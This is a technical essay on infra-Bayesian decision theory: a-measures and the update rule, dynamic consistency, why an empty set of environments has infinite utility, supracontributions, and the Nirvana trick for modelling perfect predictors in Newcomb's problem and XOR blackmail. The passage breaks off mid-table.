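The calculation after heads leaves out what the policy would have earned on tails. In the original example, an agent that says "tails" on tails earns 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from that branch in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. We recover the original comparison by weighting the rewards after heads by the probability of heads and adding these amounts.

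| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.00 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.50 |

The right answer after heads depends on what the agent would have said after tails. If it was committed to saying "heads" after tails, the tails branch would have been worth 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" after heads would then have a worst case of 0.25, and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent should say "heads".

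### A-measures and the raw update

To keep track of these amounts, Kosoy and Appel replace each probability distribution with an a-measure (short for "affine measure"), a pair (m, b) where m is a measure whose total mass need not be 1 and b is a constant of at least 0. An a-measure assigns a utility function U the value m(U) + b. An ordinary distribution is an a-measure with mass 1 and b = 0. Later versions of the theory use contributions, which have b = 0 and a mass of at most 1. The lower expectation of U for a set of a-measures is the smallest value any of them assigns to U.

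Write L for the function that is 1 on every history compatible with the observation and 0 on the rest. The raw update is:

(m, b) → ( L × m, b + m((1 − L) × U) )

The infra-Bayesian update restricts the measure to what the agent observed, without rescaling it. It also adds to b the expected utility on the branches that the observation ruled out, assuming the agent would have followed its policy there. After heads, the measures for COPY and REVERSE HEADS both have mass 0.5, but b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

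Both parts of the update, the masses and the constants, matter. In the example with the light, the raw update gives P a mass of 0.5 and Q a mass of 0.01. If the agent used these masses without the constants, pressing the button would be worth 0.5 under P and 0 under Q, while leaving it alone would be worth 0.15 and 0.003. Maximin would still favor leaving it alone. Shrinking Q makes the problem worse because it lowers the values under Q, so Q is more likely to determine the minimum. The constants, 0.2 for P and 0.396 for Q, restore the utility from the cases where the light stays off, which account for most of the utility under Q.

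The rule preserves plans in general because updating leaves each policy's score unchanged. For any way of continuing after the observation, the measure gives the expected utility on the observed branch, and b gives the expected utility everywhere else. Their sum is the expected utility of the whole policy, calculated from the start. The minimum of these sums is therefore the policy's original score, so two policies that differ only after the observation keep their order, a property called dynamic consistency.

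It also lets the agent learn from the coin with an unknown bias. Suppose the agent sees one flip and then guesses the next, earning 1 if it is right. Guessing that the second flip will match the first is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 with either coin. After one head, the 0.9 coin has mass 0.9 and b = 0.01, and the 0.1 coin has mass 0.1 and b = 0.81. Guessing heads is worth 0.82 with either coin, while guessing tails is worth 0.10 with the 0.9 coin. The agent therefore prefers heads after a single flip, although it still has no probabilities for the two coins.

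Updating a credal set in this way usually produces a set that is no longer credal, because its members have different masses and constants. The new set is still manageable because the raw update is linear. Aryal and colleagues point out that a linear map creates no new corners, so their program only has to store and update the existing ones.

### Rescaling the result

A Bayesian update ends by making the probabilities add up to 1 again. The counterpart here assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1. After the raw update, let E(0) be the lower expectation if every observed history had utility 0, which is the smallest b in the set. Let E(1) be the lower expectation if every observed history had utility 1, which is the smallest sum of mass and b. Then:

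(m, b) → ( m / (E(1) − E(0)), (b − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)) )

Rescaling makes the lower expectation 0 when utility is 0 everywhere and 1 when utility is 1 everywhere. In the coin example, E(0) is 0.25 and E(1) is 0.75, so rescaling subtracts 0.25 from every score and divides the result by 0.5. The scores of 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails" become 0 and 0.5. The ranking does not change because every score is rescaled in the same way.

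If the set contains a single distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Suppose the distribution gave the observation probability p. The raw update leaves a measure of mass p and some constant b, so E(0) = b, E(1) = p + b, and their difference is p. Rescaling divides the measure by p and reduces the constant to 0, which leaves the usual conditional distribution. Aryal and colleagues checked this in their program by giving the same hypotheses about two levers to a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent with a single a-measure. The two agents' results were identical in four test environments with matched random seeds.

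If every member of the set gave the observation probability zero, the raw update turns every measure into the zero measure. E(1) and E(0) are then equal, so rescaling would divide by zero, just as Bayes' rule would. The agent can still compute raw scores, but they are the same for every action, so they can't help it choose.

When only some members gave the observation probability zero, conditioning each member separately requires dropping those members, whereas the raw update keeps each of them as a pair (0, b). One such pair can be enough to make rescaling fail. If a member that ruled out the observation has b = 0.2 and no other member has a lower constant, the worst case is 0.2 whatever the agent does next, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one action over another.

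### Beliefs that depend on the utility function

The raw update depends on the agent's utility function U, so an infra-Bayesian agent cannot update without knowing U. Bayes' rule needs only the distribution and the observation. The difference shows up in a version of Ellsberg's urn problem that *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses to test update rules.

An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. In the numerical version of this example, the chance of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent bets on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, choosing either black or red, and a correct bet pays 1. In one game a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays 1 whichever bet the agent chose. Before it bets, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow.

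| Game | Black, judged beforehand | Red, judged beforehand | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow pays 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Black |
| Yellow pays 1 | 7/12 | 2/3 | Red |

Betting on black is safer when yellow pays nothing, because the chance of black is known. When yellow pays 1, betting on red is safer, because the chance of red or yellow is exactly 2/3. If the agent then learns that the ball is not yellow, conditioning each distribution separately gives black a worst case of 4/9 and red a worst case of 3/7 in both games. The agent therefore bets on black in both, abandoning its plan to bet on red in the second.

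The infra-Bayesian update gives different values in the two games. If yellow would have paid nothing, black is worth 4/7 and red 3/7 after rescaling. If yellow would have paid 1, black is worth 4/9 and red 5/9. The agent follows the better plan in both games, but its belief about a ball it knows is not yellow depends on what yellow would have paid. This cannot happen with a single distribution, because the ruled-out branch adds the same constant to every score and rescaling removes it.

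The same dependence affects the prior over hypotheses. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent can update each hypothesis separately, multiply that hypothesis's prior weight by E(1) − E(0), and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. For a hypothesis that contains one distribution, this factor is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. For other sets, they interpret the factor as a measure of how much is at stake on the observed branch.

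Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 each to the urn hypothesis above and the hypothesis that all three colors are equally likely. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, the weight of the urn hypothesis falls to 7/15 if yellow would have paid nothing and rises to 9/17 if yellow would have paid 1. If nothing the agent does can matter any more under a hypothesis, that hypothesis gets weight zero, and the agent decides using only the others.

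Hanany and Klibanoff preserve the earlier plan in a different way. Their method keeps ordinary probabilities but conditions only some members of the set, selected according to the options available and the plan chosen. So here too, the updated beliefs depend on more than the observation. For example, when yellow pays nothing, the method can keep the members that make black at least as likely as red, and when yellow pays 1, it can keep those that make red at least as likely as black.

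They also prove that an updated set of ordinary probability distributions can't always preserve the agent's whole ranking of plans, even when it preserves the choice of the best one. In their proof, two bets are tied with a worst case of 2.5 before the draw. Keeping the best plan best requires the lowest chance of black after the update to be exactly 4/7, which breaks the tie by making one bet worth 27/7 and the other 25/7. A-measures preserve the tie because their constants keep both raw scores at 2.5.

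The principle behind the infra-Bayesian update rule appeared earlier, in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1991), which derives preferences after an event from preferences before it. To compare two acts given the event, one specifies what both would yield if the event did not happen, then asks which act was better beforehand. In comments on the post *job offering help communicate infrabayesianism*, a founder of infra-Bayesianism credited the article's 1993 version with the correct update rule in another mathematical form.

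Hanany and Klibanoff, however, count the maximum-likelihood rule studied in that article among those that break plans. The two assessments are compatible, because whether updating preserves the plan depends on the outcome one specifies for the case in which the event does not happen. Updating preserves the plan if one specifies what the agent's own plan would yield in that case. If one specifies the best possible outcome instead, the result is a rule associated with the statistician Arthur Dempster, which bets on red in both urn games and so breaks the plan when yellow pays nothing.

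### Whether the later self should heed the earlier one

There are practical arguments for dynamic consistency. In the urn game where yellow pays 1, an agent that conditions separately bets on black, which has a worst case of 7/12 when judged beforehand. If the agent had to bet without learning whether the ball was yellow, it would bet on red and guarantee 2/3. It would therefore give up as much as 1/12 to avoid free information. Hanany and Klibanoff add that inconsistent agents can end up with worse outcomes than others that were available to them.

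The alternative view is that an agent should care only about what can still happen. *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2018) develops an update rule on this principle, which it calls consequentialism. Under the rule, the value of an option after an event depends only on what the option yields if that event is true. Such agents evaluate plans by working backward and have no change in preferences to regret, but they may care about when they learn something even if they cannot use the information.

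One reader made a similar objection to Kosoy and Appel, asking why an agent that has seen the coin land heads should listen to an earlier self who insists on "tails". The reader thought the version in which saying "heads" guarantees 0.1 favored the later self. Kosoy replied that one could ask the same of a Bayesian, who could also disregard a subjective prior after an observation. Bayes' rule describes what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions, and the infra-Bayesian rule does the same for sets. In another reply, the reader was asked whether they would pay beforehand to be bound to hand over the money in counterfactual mugging.

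The comparison with Bayes' rule is only partly convincing. Hanany and Klibanoff agree that dynamic consistency is the main justification for Bayesian updating. But in ordinary problems, where nobody predicts the agent's policy, a Bayesian can follow its earlier plan and still ignore the branches that did not happen. The urn games show that a maximin agent must sometimes either abandon its earlier plan or take those branches into account.

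Kosoy's other argument, which matters more for the theory, is that regret compares complete policies from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to keep regret low should keep evaluating policies from that standpoint. She allowed an exception when an agent's earlier self has reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its own, for example because the later self has the results of computations the earlier one had not yet carried out.

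Another reader doubted that agents with limited computing power need full consistency, especially if they revise their basic concepts as they meet new situations. The reply was that there is little reason to settle for less when the mathematics already provides full consistency, though a practical algorithm might use a simpler update and lose some utility. The founder who credited Gilboa and Schmeidler with the update rule doubted that it was necessary for the learning guarantees and thought good learning algorithms mattered more in practice.

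## Why an empty set of environments has infinite utility

An agent's set of environments can be empty, and maximin then needs a value for the minimum over an empty set. This can happen when two claims conflict. If one claim puts the chance of red between 0.2 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.7 and 0.9, no distribution satisfies both. It can also happen when a hypothesis covers the agent's own behavior. If the agent never bets on red in any environment in the set, then no environment is consistent with the agent betting on red.

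Levi, like Gilboa and Schmeidler, required sets of probabilities to be non-empty, so none of them had to assign a utility to the empty set. Kosoy and Appel allow empty sets and give them infinite utility. They treat this as a standard fact about minima, without arguing for it at length. The urn derivations below are not theirs, but require only the definition of the lower expectation.

### The guarantee of a set with no members

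The lower expectation is also the largest number u such that the policy yields at least u in every member of the set. If the chance of red is between 0.2 and 0.6, a bet on black yields at least 0.4 in every member. The distribution with red at 0.6 is a counterexample to a lower bound of 0.5.

Any claim about every member of an empty set is true, because the set has no member for which it could be false. So "every member yields at least 0.5" is true of an empty set, just as "every phone in the room is off" is true of a room without phones. The claim is still true if 0.5 is replaced with 100 or a billion. Since every number is a guaranteed minimum, there is no largest guarantee, and the value is infinite.

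An empty set has infinite utility because the rule takes a minimum. A rule that scored policies by their best case would take a maximum, which is the smallest number that no member exceeds. For an empty set, every number meets that condition, however low, so the maximum is minus infinity. Appel made a similar point to a reader who asked about other rules, saying that a contradiction would have to count as hell for an agent that reasoned from the best case. Under either rule, the imagined chooser would pick an empty set last.

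### Smaller sets guarantee more

Removing members from a set can raise the minimum or leave it unchanged, but it can never lower it.

| Chance of red | Worst case, bet on red | Worst case, bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Exactly 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Removing the last distribution leaves the empty set, where a bet on black must therefore be worth at least 0.8. If we start instead from a set whose only member makes black certain, the bet is worth 1. The empty set is also a subset of that set, so the bet must be worth at least 1 there. The same argument, starting from a set whose only member makes red certain, shows that a bet on red must also be worth at least 1.

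Unions lead to the same conclusion. When we pool two sets, the worst case over the union is the smaller of the two worst cases. Pooling a set with the empty set adds no members, so it can't change the result:

value of A = min(value of A, value of the empty set)

If the empty set were worth 0, pooling it with the range from 0.2 to 0.3 would lower the value of a bet on black from 0.7 to 0, even though pooling adds no distributions. The empty set must therefore have a value that never lowers a minimum, just as an empty sum is 0 because adding 0 never changes a total.

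These two arguments give a lower bound on the empty set's value, but they don't show that it must be infinite. Nothing in an empty set distinguishes one bet from another, so it is natural to use a single value for all policies and payoffs. That value must be infinite if payoffs can be arbitrarily large, but 1 is high enough if no utility exceeds 1.

Kosoy and Appel find the same split in their theory of a-measures, which are pairs of a measure m and a constant b. They represent each hypothesis by the largest set of a-measures that has the right lower expectations, so the set contains every a-measure that would not lower any of them. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The a-measure (0, 1), which has no mass and a constant of 1, gives every utility function the value 1. It never lowers a minimum, so it belongs to every hypothesis and to every intersection of hypotheses. If utilities can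 reach 5, however, (0, 1) could lower a guarantee of 5 to 1, so it does not belong to every hypothesis and an intersection can be empty.

Their early posts combined an infinite reward for contradictions with utilities between 0 and 1. Appel later blamed this mismatch for much of the posts' complicated machinery.

### What infinity does to a mixture

An agent with a prior over several hypotheses mixes them into one set. Each member of that set is an average of one member from every hypothesis, weighted by the prior. If a hypothesis is empty and has any positive weight, however small, no such average can be formed, so the mixture is empty and its worst-case utility is infinite. Averaging the hypotheses' worst-case utilities gives the same result, since 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × ∞ is infinite.

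A hypothesis that is empty for every policy gives every policy infinite value, so the agent has no basis for choosing. If the hypothesis is empty only for some policies, the agent prefers those to all others. Suppose the agent with the urn gives a weight of 0.001 to a hypothesis under which it never bets on red. Betting on red leaves that hypothesis empty and so has infinite value, even though it scores lowest of the three options under the main hypothesis.

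The same thing happens when a single hypothesis assigns some probability to a contradiction. An option with a 0.9 chance of utility 0.3 and a 0.1 chance of a contradiction has infinite expected utility. So does an option with a 0.999 chance of utility 0 and a 0.001 chance of a contradiction. The agent cannot rank these options, and it prefers either of them to a certain utility of 0.99.

### Contributions and missing mass

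The later versions of the theory avoid this problem by keeping utilities between 0 and 1 and using contributions, which are measures whose total mass is at most 1. An ordinary probability distribution is a contribution with a total mass of exactly 1. If the probabilities of all possible histories add up to 0.9, the missing 0.1 is the probability of a contradiction.

Gelb evaluates contributions by their expected loss, where the loss L is 1 − U. A contradiction has no history attached to it, so it adds nothing to the loss. If θ is a contribution, its value in terms of utility is therefore:

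value of θ = 1 − θ(L) = θ(U) + (1 − mass of θ)

The second step holds because θ(L) is the mass of θ minus θ(U). Missing mass counts as utility 1, the highest possible. In the notation of the update rule, θ is the a-measure with measure θ and b = 1 − mass. Contributions need no constant for losses, but converting to utilities introduces one.

This gives the option with a 0.1 chance of a contradiction a value of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37.

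| Option | Contradiction worth infinity | Contradiction worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 chance of utility 0.3, 0.1 chance of contradiction | ∞ | 0.370 |
| 0.999 chance of utility 0, 0.001 chance of contradiction | ∞ | 0.001 |
| Utility 0.5 for certain | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| Certain contradiction | ∞ | 1.000 |

With a value of 1, the agent can rank all four options, and it takes the certain 0.5 over either of the risky ones.

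A hypothesis is now a set of contributions. One contribution is smaller than another if it gives no event more mass than the other does. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. Including the smaller ones does not affect the worst case, because removing mass from a history replaces its utility, which is at most 1, with a utility of exactly 1, so the value cannot fall.

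To turn a credal set into a supracontribution, Gelb adds every contribution smaller than one of its members, and also the zero measure, which gives no mass to anything. The zero measure is already among the smaller contributions unless the credal set is empty, in which case it is the only member of the result. This supracontribution is called bottom, written ⊥, and its value is 0 + (1 − 0) = 1.

Since ⊥ has a member, mixing it with another hypothesis no longer produces an empty set. Suppose the agent gives ⊥ a weight of 0.001 and the usual urn hypothesis a weight of 0.999. A bet on black is then worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006. Every other policy also gains 0.001 from ⊥, so the ranking stays the same, as it did in the example where the meteor struck whatever the agent did.

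A hypothesis that yields ⊥ only when the agent bets on red can still change the ranking, but now only if its weight is large enough. Suppose it has weight w and agrees with the usual hypothesis about the other two options. A bet on red is then worth 0.2 × (1 − w) + w. At a weight of 0.001 that is 0.2008, below the 0.45 from declining. The agent prefers to bet on red only when w exceeds 0.3125.

The drawback of the repair is that the top of the utility scale affects decisions. Suppose the agent can have either the option worth 0.37, which includes a possible contradiction, or a certain 0.35. It chooses the first. If nothing in the problem has a utility above 0.5, we could just as well end the scale at 0.5 and count a contradiction as 0.5. The first option is then worth 0.27 + 0.05 = 0.32, so the agent takes the certain 0.35, even though nothing that can happen has changed. Ordinary expected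 utility doesn't have this problem, because it assigns nothing to contradictions.

Missing mass can also build up over time. Gelb defines a semi-environment as an environment in which the probabilities of the next observation may add up to less than 1. If each step has a 0.01 chance of a contradiction, the mass remaining after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Even if every possible history has utility 0, the value is about 0.63. Utility is assigned to complete histories, so if a contradiction occurs late, the poor results before it don't count.

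### Partial contradictions

Supracontributions can represent claims that conflict only slightly. Kosoy and Appel combine two hypotheses by intersecting them, though their posts do not apply this to the urn. One of the two claims from the start puts the chance of red between 0.2 and 0.6, and the other puts it between 0.7 and 0.9. The two credal sets do not overlap, so their intersection is empty and every bet has infinite value under the first convention.

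The supracontributions do overlap. Every contribution in the first gives red a mass of at most 0.6, and every contribution in the second gives black a mass of at most 0.3. The largest contribution that belongs to both has these masses, so a mass of 0.1 is missing. A bet on red is worth 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, a bet on black is worth 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and declining is worth 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.505. The agent therefore bets on red, which is sensible because the distributions that come closest to satisfying both claims put the chance of red between 0.6 and 0.7.

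Gelb describes supracontributions as fuzzy sets, which are sets that things can belong to by degree. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest fraction of it that the supracontribution contains. In this example, the distribution with a 2/3 chance of red belongs to degree 0.9, because nine tenths of it gives red 0.6 and black 0.3, and no distribution belongs to degree 1. In ⊥, every distribution belongs to degree 0.

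A reader of Gelb's post noticed that contributions correspond to the weighted probability measures studied by Halpern and Leung, with the total mass as the weight. Kosoy replied that the decision rules differ. Halpern and Leung minimize the largest weighted regret, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true distribution. Kosoy thinks that rule works poorly for agents that have to learn.

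### Judging an action by its own hypothesis

Some hypotheses describe the whole world, including what the agent will do. To evaluate an action under such a hypothesis, the agent has to condition on taking that action. Kosoy and Appel do this with the raw update, except that b receives the full mass of the excluded branches, as if their utility were 1. This is the same as keeping the histories compatible with the action unchanged and sending all the others to ⊥.

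The value assigned to excluded branches, here 1, determines which members of the set affect the decision. Suppose one distribution gives an action probability 0.2 and another gives it 0.8. If excluded branches counted as 0, the first would have mass 0.2 and the second 0.8, both with b = 0. The first would tend to have the lower value, so the agent would judge the action mainly by the distribution that gives it the lower probability. If excluded branches count as 1, b is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The first distribution's value is then at least 0.8, so the minimum usually comes from the second.

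Appel applied this rule to the cosmic ray problem, a standard argument against evidential decision theory. An agent can go left for a utility of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Cosmic rays occasionally hit the agent and flip its choice, and the damage reduces its utility to 0. If the agent is nearly certain that it will choose left, going right is strong evidence of cosmic rays. An agent that follows evidential decision theory therefore goes left, which confirms its belief.

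The infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on how one writes the hypothesis. Appel compared three versions.

| Distributions in the hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 0.999, right because of rays with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.9990 | Right |
| (a) Certainly left; (b) certainly right because of rays | 0.4000 | 0.0000 | Left |
| (a) As in the top row; (b) right with probability 0.999, left because of rays with probability 0.001 | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | Right |

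In the top row, the agent chooses right for a bad reason. Going right has a mass of 0.001 and a utility of 0 there, so all of the 0.999 comes from the missing mass. The agent would choose anything it considered this unlikely. As Appel noted, being confident that it won't launch nuclear weapons should not be an agent's reason for launching them.

The other two rows each contain a distribution under which the agent goes left and another under which it goes right. The agent judges each action mainly by the distribution that makes it likely. It goes left if going right causes the rays, and right if the rays are just a rare accident. Appel concluded that a hypothesis about the agent's own behavior should leave its action almost completely open. Knightian uncertainty fits here because the agent can look up any prediction of its own action and do something else. Kosoy raised the same paradox of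 self-reference about agents with perfect models of themselves.

Infinite utility makes this condition much stricter, because conditioning on an action then eliminates every distribution that gives any probability to a different action. In the top and bottom rows of the table, no distribution remains for either action, so left and right both have infinite value. Only the middle row, where each action is certain under some distribution, still gives an answer.

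### Who chooses the empty branch

The effect of an empty set also depends on who decides whether to enter it. Suppose one branch has utility 0.3 and the other leads to an empty set.

| Who selects the branch | Empty branch worth infinity | Empty branch worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Chance, with probability 0.1 of the empty branch | ∞ | 0.37 |
| The agent | ∞ | 1.00 |

Murphy takes the minimum, so he picks the branch worth 0.3, and the empty branch doesn't change the result. The theory uses this case for predictors. Murphy picks the prediction and avoids any that the agent's policy would contradict. Some versions replace ⊥ with an imaginary state of maximal reward called Nirvana, which has the same effect.

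The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case utility, so it prefers a branch with no possible outcomes, where the worst case is infinite. This can happen in the backward recursion for step-by-step models. If the agent with the urn had a fourth action, and its hypothesis allowed no next state after that action, the agent would choose it.

| Action | Next-state distributions | Guaranteed utility |
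|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | Chance of red 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Bet on black | Chance of red 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Decline | Chance of red 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Fourth action | None | ∞, or 1 with ⊥ |

The agent chooses the fourth action because its hypothesis makes that action impossible. The guarantee is formally correct, since no environment in the hypothesis contradicts it. But if the agent does take the action, the true environment was not in the hypothesis, and the result may be far worse than 0.45.

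Modal decision theory, an earlier proposal in which an agent acts on what it can prove about its actions, behaves similarly. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, it can also prove that taking the action would lead to the highest utility, because anything follows from a false premise. It then takes the action. Appel argues that modal decision theory is a special case of the infra-Bayesian framework.

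If the agent has other hypotheses, it can recover from a false belief that an action is impossible. Once it takes the action, the mistaken hypothesis yields ⊥. For ⊥, E(1) and E(0) are both 1, so the update gives the hypothesis weight zero and the agent uses only the others afterwards. However, the agent must take the action once to learn this, and even one attempt can be harmful. Whether this attraction to impossible actions is a defect of the theory depends partly on whether a well-built hypothesis would ever make such an action available to the agent.

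## How the theory represents a predictor that cannot be wrong

If a predictor is never wrong, some combinations of prediction and action cannot happen. In Newcomb's problem, for example, nobody takes both boxes and finds the million. Kosoy and Appel give these combinations the highest possible value and let Murphy choose the prediction, so he picks one that matches the agent's action.

### Why ordinary environments are not enough

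An ordinary environment gives the probabilities of the next observation from the history and the latest action. In counterfactual mugging, Omega rewards the agent on tails only if it would have paid on heads. When the coin lands tails, Omega asks for nothing, so an agent that would have paid has the same history as one that would have refused. An ordinary environment cannot represent Omega's rule because it must give both agents the same probability of a reward.

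This difficulty is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem. The agent makes a single choice and then sees its winnings, so we could use an environment in which taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000. The payoffs are right, but in this environment Omega fills the box after the choice. Whoever writes down the environment must first work out that the prediction will match the action.

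Suppose we model the events in their correct order, with Omega filling the box first, and treat the prediction as ordinary Knightian uncertainty. The set then contains one environment with a full box and one with an empty box. Taking one box yields $1 million or $0, and taking both yields $1,001,000 or $1,000. The worst case is $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, so a maximin agent takes both. In counterfactual mugging, Murphy chooses an Omega that never pays out on tails, so the agent keeps its $100. Both answers are poor because Murphy can combine any prediction with any policy, including combinations that a perfect predictor rules out.

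Gelb describes a Newcombian problem by a function ν, where ν(π, o₁ … oₙ) is the probability distribution over the next observation, given a policy π and the observations so far. The function doesn't take actions as a separate input, because a deterministic policy and the observations determine them. V(π) is the expected utility of an agent that follows π when the predictor also foresees π. The best policy is the one with the highest V(π), and updateless decision theory recommends the same policy.

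However, the decision rule and learning results from earlier sections concern sets of environments, and ν is not an environment. Kosoy and Appel wanted to turn any such ν into a set of environments for which maximin selects the best policy.

### One environment for each policy

Kosoy and Appel worked out their method, known as the Nirvana trick, in the technical post *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020). It has four steps:

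1. List every deterministic policy that the agent could follow.
2. For each one, build an environment in which the predictor has foreseen that policy. This environment responds to the history and the agent's actions in the ordinary way, and the agent's real policy has no effect on it.
3. Add a special observation called Nirvana, which occurs as soon as the agent's action differs from what the written policy would have done in the same situation. It ends the history and counts as infinite reward.
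4. Put all these environments into one set and apply maximin.

Newcomb's problem has two policies and therefore two environments. The amounts in brackets are what the agent would get without the Nirvana rule.

| Agent's policy | "One box" written in, box full | "Both boxes" written in, box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | ∞ ($0) | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | ∞ ($1,001,000) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

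For each policy the agent considers, Murphy picks the environment with that policy written into it, since the other one has infinite value. The agent therefore chooses as if its policy determined the prediction. It compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one.

The box is full in one environment and empty in the other, whatever the agent's policy. The dependence on policy comes from the maximin formula, because changing the policy can change which environment gives the minimum.

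The set must include an environment for every policy. Suppose a designer is sure that the agent will take one box and leaves out the environment for taking both. In the only environment left, taking both boxes leads to Nirvana, so the agent takes both for an infinite reward it will never receive. Kosoy and Appel exclude such cases by requiring that, for every policy, Murphy have at least one option with no chance of Nirvana. The trick also gives them another reason to restrict the agent to deterministic policies, since an agent with a private coin would have some chance of departing from any policy written into an environment.

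Another condition limits how much the distant future can affect the present. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the condition allows an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. It forbids an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will take one box forever, because a change of policy in some extremely late round would then change what happens today.

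The proof that a best policy exists uses this condition. Without it, there may be no best policy. Suppose a predictor immediately pays 1 − 1/n to an agent that will first take both boxes in round n, and pays nothing to an agent that never will. If nothing else matters, no policy is best, because waiting one more round always raises the payment but waiting forever forfeits it. An agent that waits until round one million gets 0.999999 and an agent that waits forever gets 0, although they behave identically for the first 999,999 rounds.

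The number of environments grows quickly. With two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 situations in which the agent has to act, so there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies. The construction defines a hypothesis precisely, but a program could list its members only for the smallest problems.

### A state that contains the prediction

Gelb's 2025 version builds the same idea into a step-by-step model called a fuzzy supra-POMDP. It extends the supra-MDP from the tiger example by letting the state be hidden from the agent ("PO" stands for "partially observable") and by having the transition kernel return a supracontribution, so the total probability can be less than 1.

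Each state consists of a written policy, which is the one that Omega has foreseen, and the observations so far in the current round. The agent sees only the latest observation. At the start of a round, the written policy could be any policy at all, with no probabilities attached. The rest of the model depends on what the agent does:

- If the agent's action agrees with the written policy, ν gives the probabilities of the next observation, and the written policy stays the same.
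- If the action disagrees with the written policy, the kernel returns ⊥.
- After the last observation of a round, a new round begins, again with complete uncertainty about the written policy.

A value of 1 for ⊥ replaces the infinite reward. Murphy now chooses through a copolicy, which picks the written policy at the start of each round.

For Newcomb's problem, Gelb gives $1 million a utility of 1 and $1,000 a utility of 0. She does not assign a utility to $1,001,000 because that outcome never occurs in the model.

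| Written policy | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Sees $1 million, utility 1 | ⊥, value 1 |
| Both boxes | ⊥, value 1 | Sees $1,000, utility 0 |

An agent that takes both boxes loses all its mass if the written policy is "one box". That state would have a value of 1, so Murphy chooses "both boxes", and the agent scores 0. An agent that takes one box loses all its mass if the written policy is "both boxes", so that state is worth 1. The state where the written policy is "one box" is also worth 1, because $1 million is at the top of the utility scale, so Murphy has no reason to prefer either. If we lowered the utility of $1 million to 0.9, he would choose "one box" and the agent would score 0.9. Taking one box scores higher than taking both with either utility. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, while causal decision theory recommends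 taking both.

No policy as a whole leads to ⊥. If an agent follows policy π and Murphy writes in π, the agent's actions match the written policy at every step, no mass disappears, and the agent's expected utility is V(π). The urn agent's fourth action in the previous section was different because its hypothesis contained no next state for that action under any choice by Murphy. A hypothesis built from ν contains a possible world for every policy, so the agent can't get the value of a contradiction just by doing something the hypothesis rules out.

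A policy's score also can't exceed V(π), because Murphy can always choose the matching state, but it can be lower if another state is worse for the agent. Whether the agent chooses well depends on how much Murphy can gain by writing in the wrong policy, and in Newcomb's problem he gains nothing.

The analysis is the same for any number of rounds. Gelb points out that if an agent has the model among its hypotheses and plays repeatedly against a real Omega, it has to learn to take one box to keep its regret low.

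### XOR blackmail

Gelb's next example, XOR blackmail, is a problem in which evidential decision theory gives bad advice.

A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly. He considers sending a letter that asks for $1,000 and states that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. He sends the letter only if it is true. (XOR is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".)

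An owner who would pay therefore gets the letter when there are no termites, which happens 99% of the time. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites. Paying doesn't affect the chance of termites, which is 1% for both. On average, the owner who pays loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and the owner who refuses loses $10,000.

A loss of $1 million has a utility of 0, a loss of $1,000 has a utility of 0.999, and no loss has a utility of 1. The table shows every transition in a round.

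| Written policy | Observation | Probability | Utility if the agent would pay | Utility if the agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter | 0.99 | 0.999 | ⊥, counts as 1 |
| Pay | No letter | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Letter | 0.01 | ⊥, counts as 1 | 0 |
| Refuse | No letter | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

In the rows without a letter, the agent has nothing to decide, so it cannot contradict the written policy. The value of each policy under each prediction is its expected utility.

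| Agent's policy | "Pay" written in | "Refuse" written in | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.98901 | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1 | 0.98901 |
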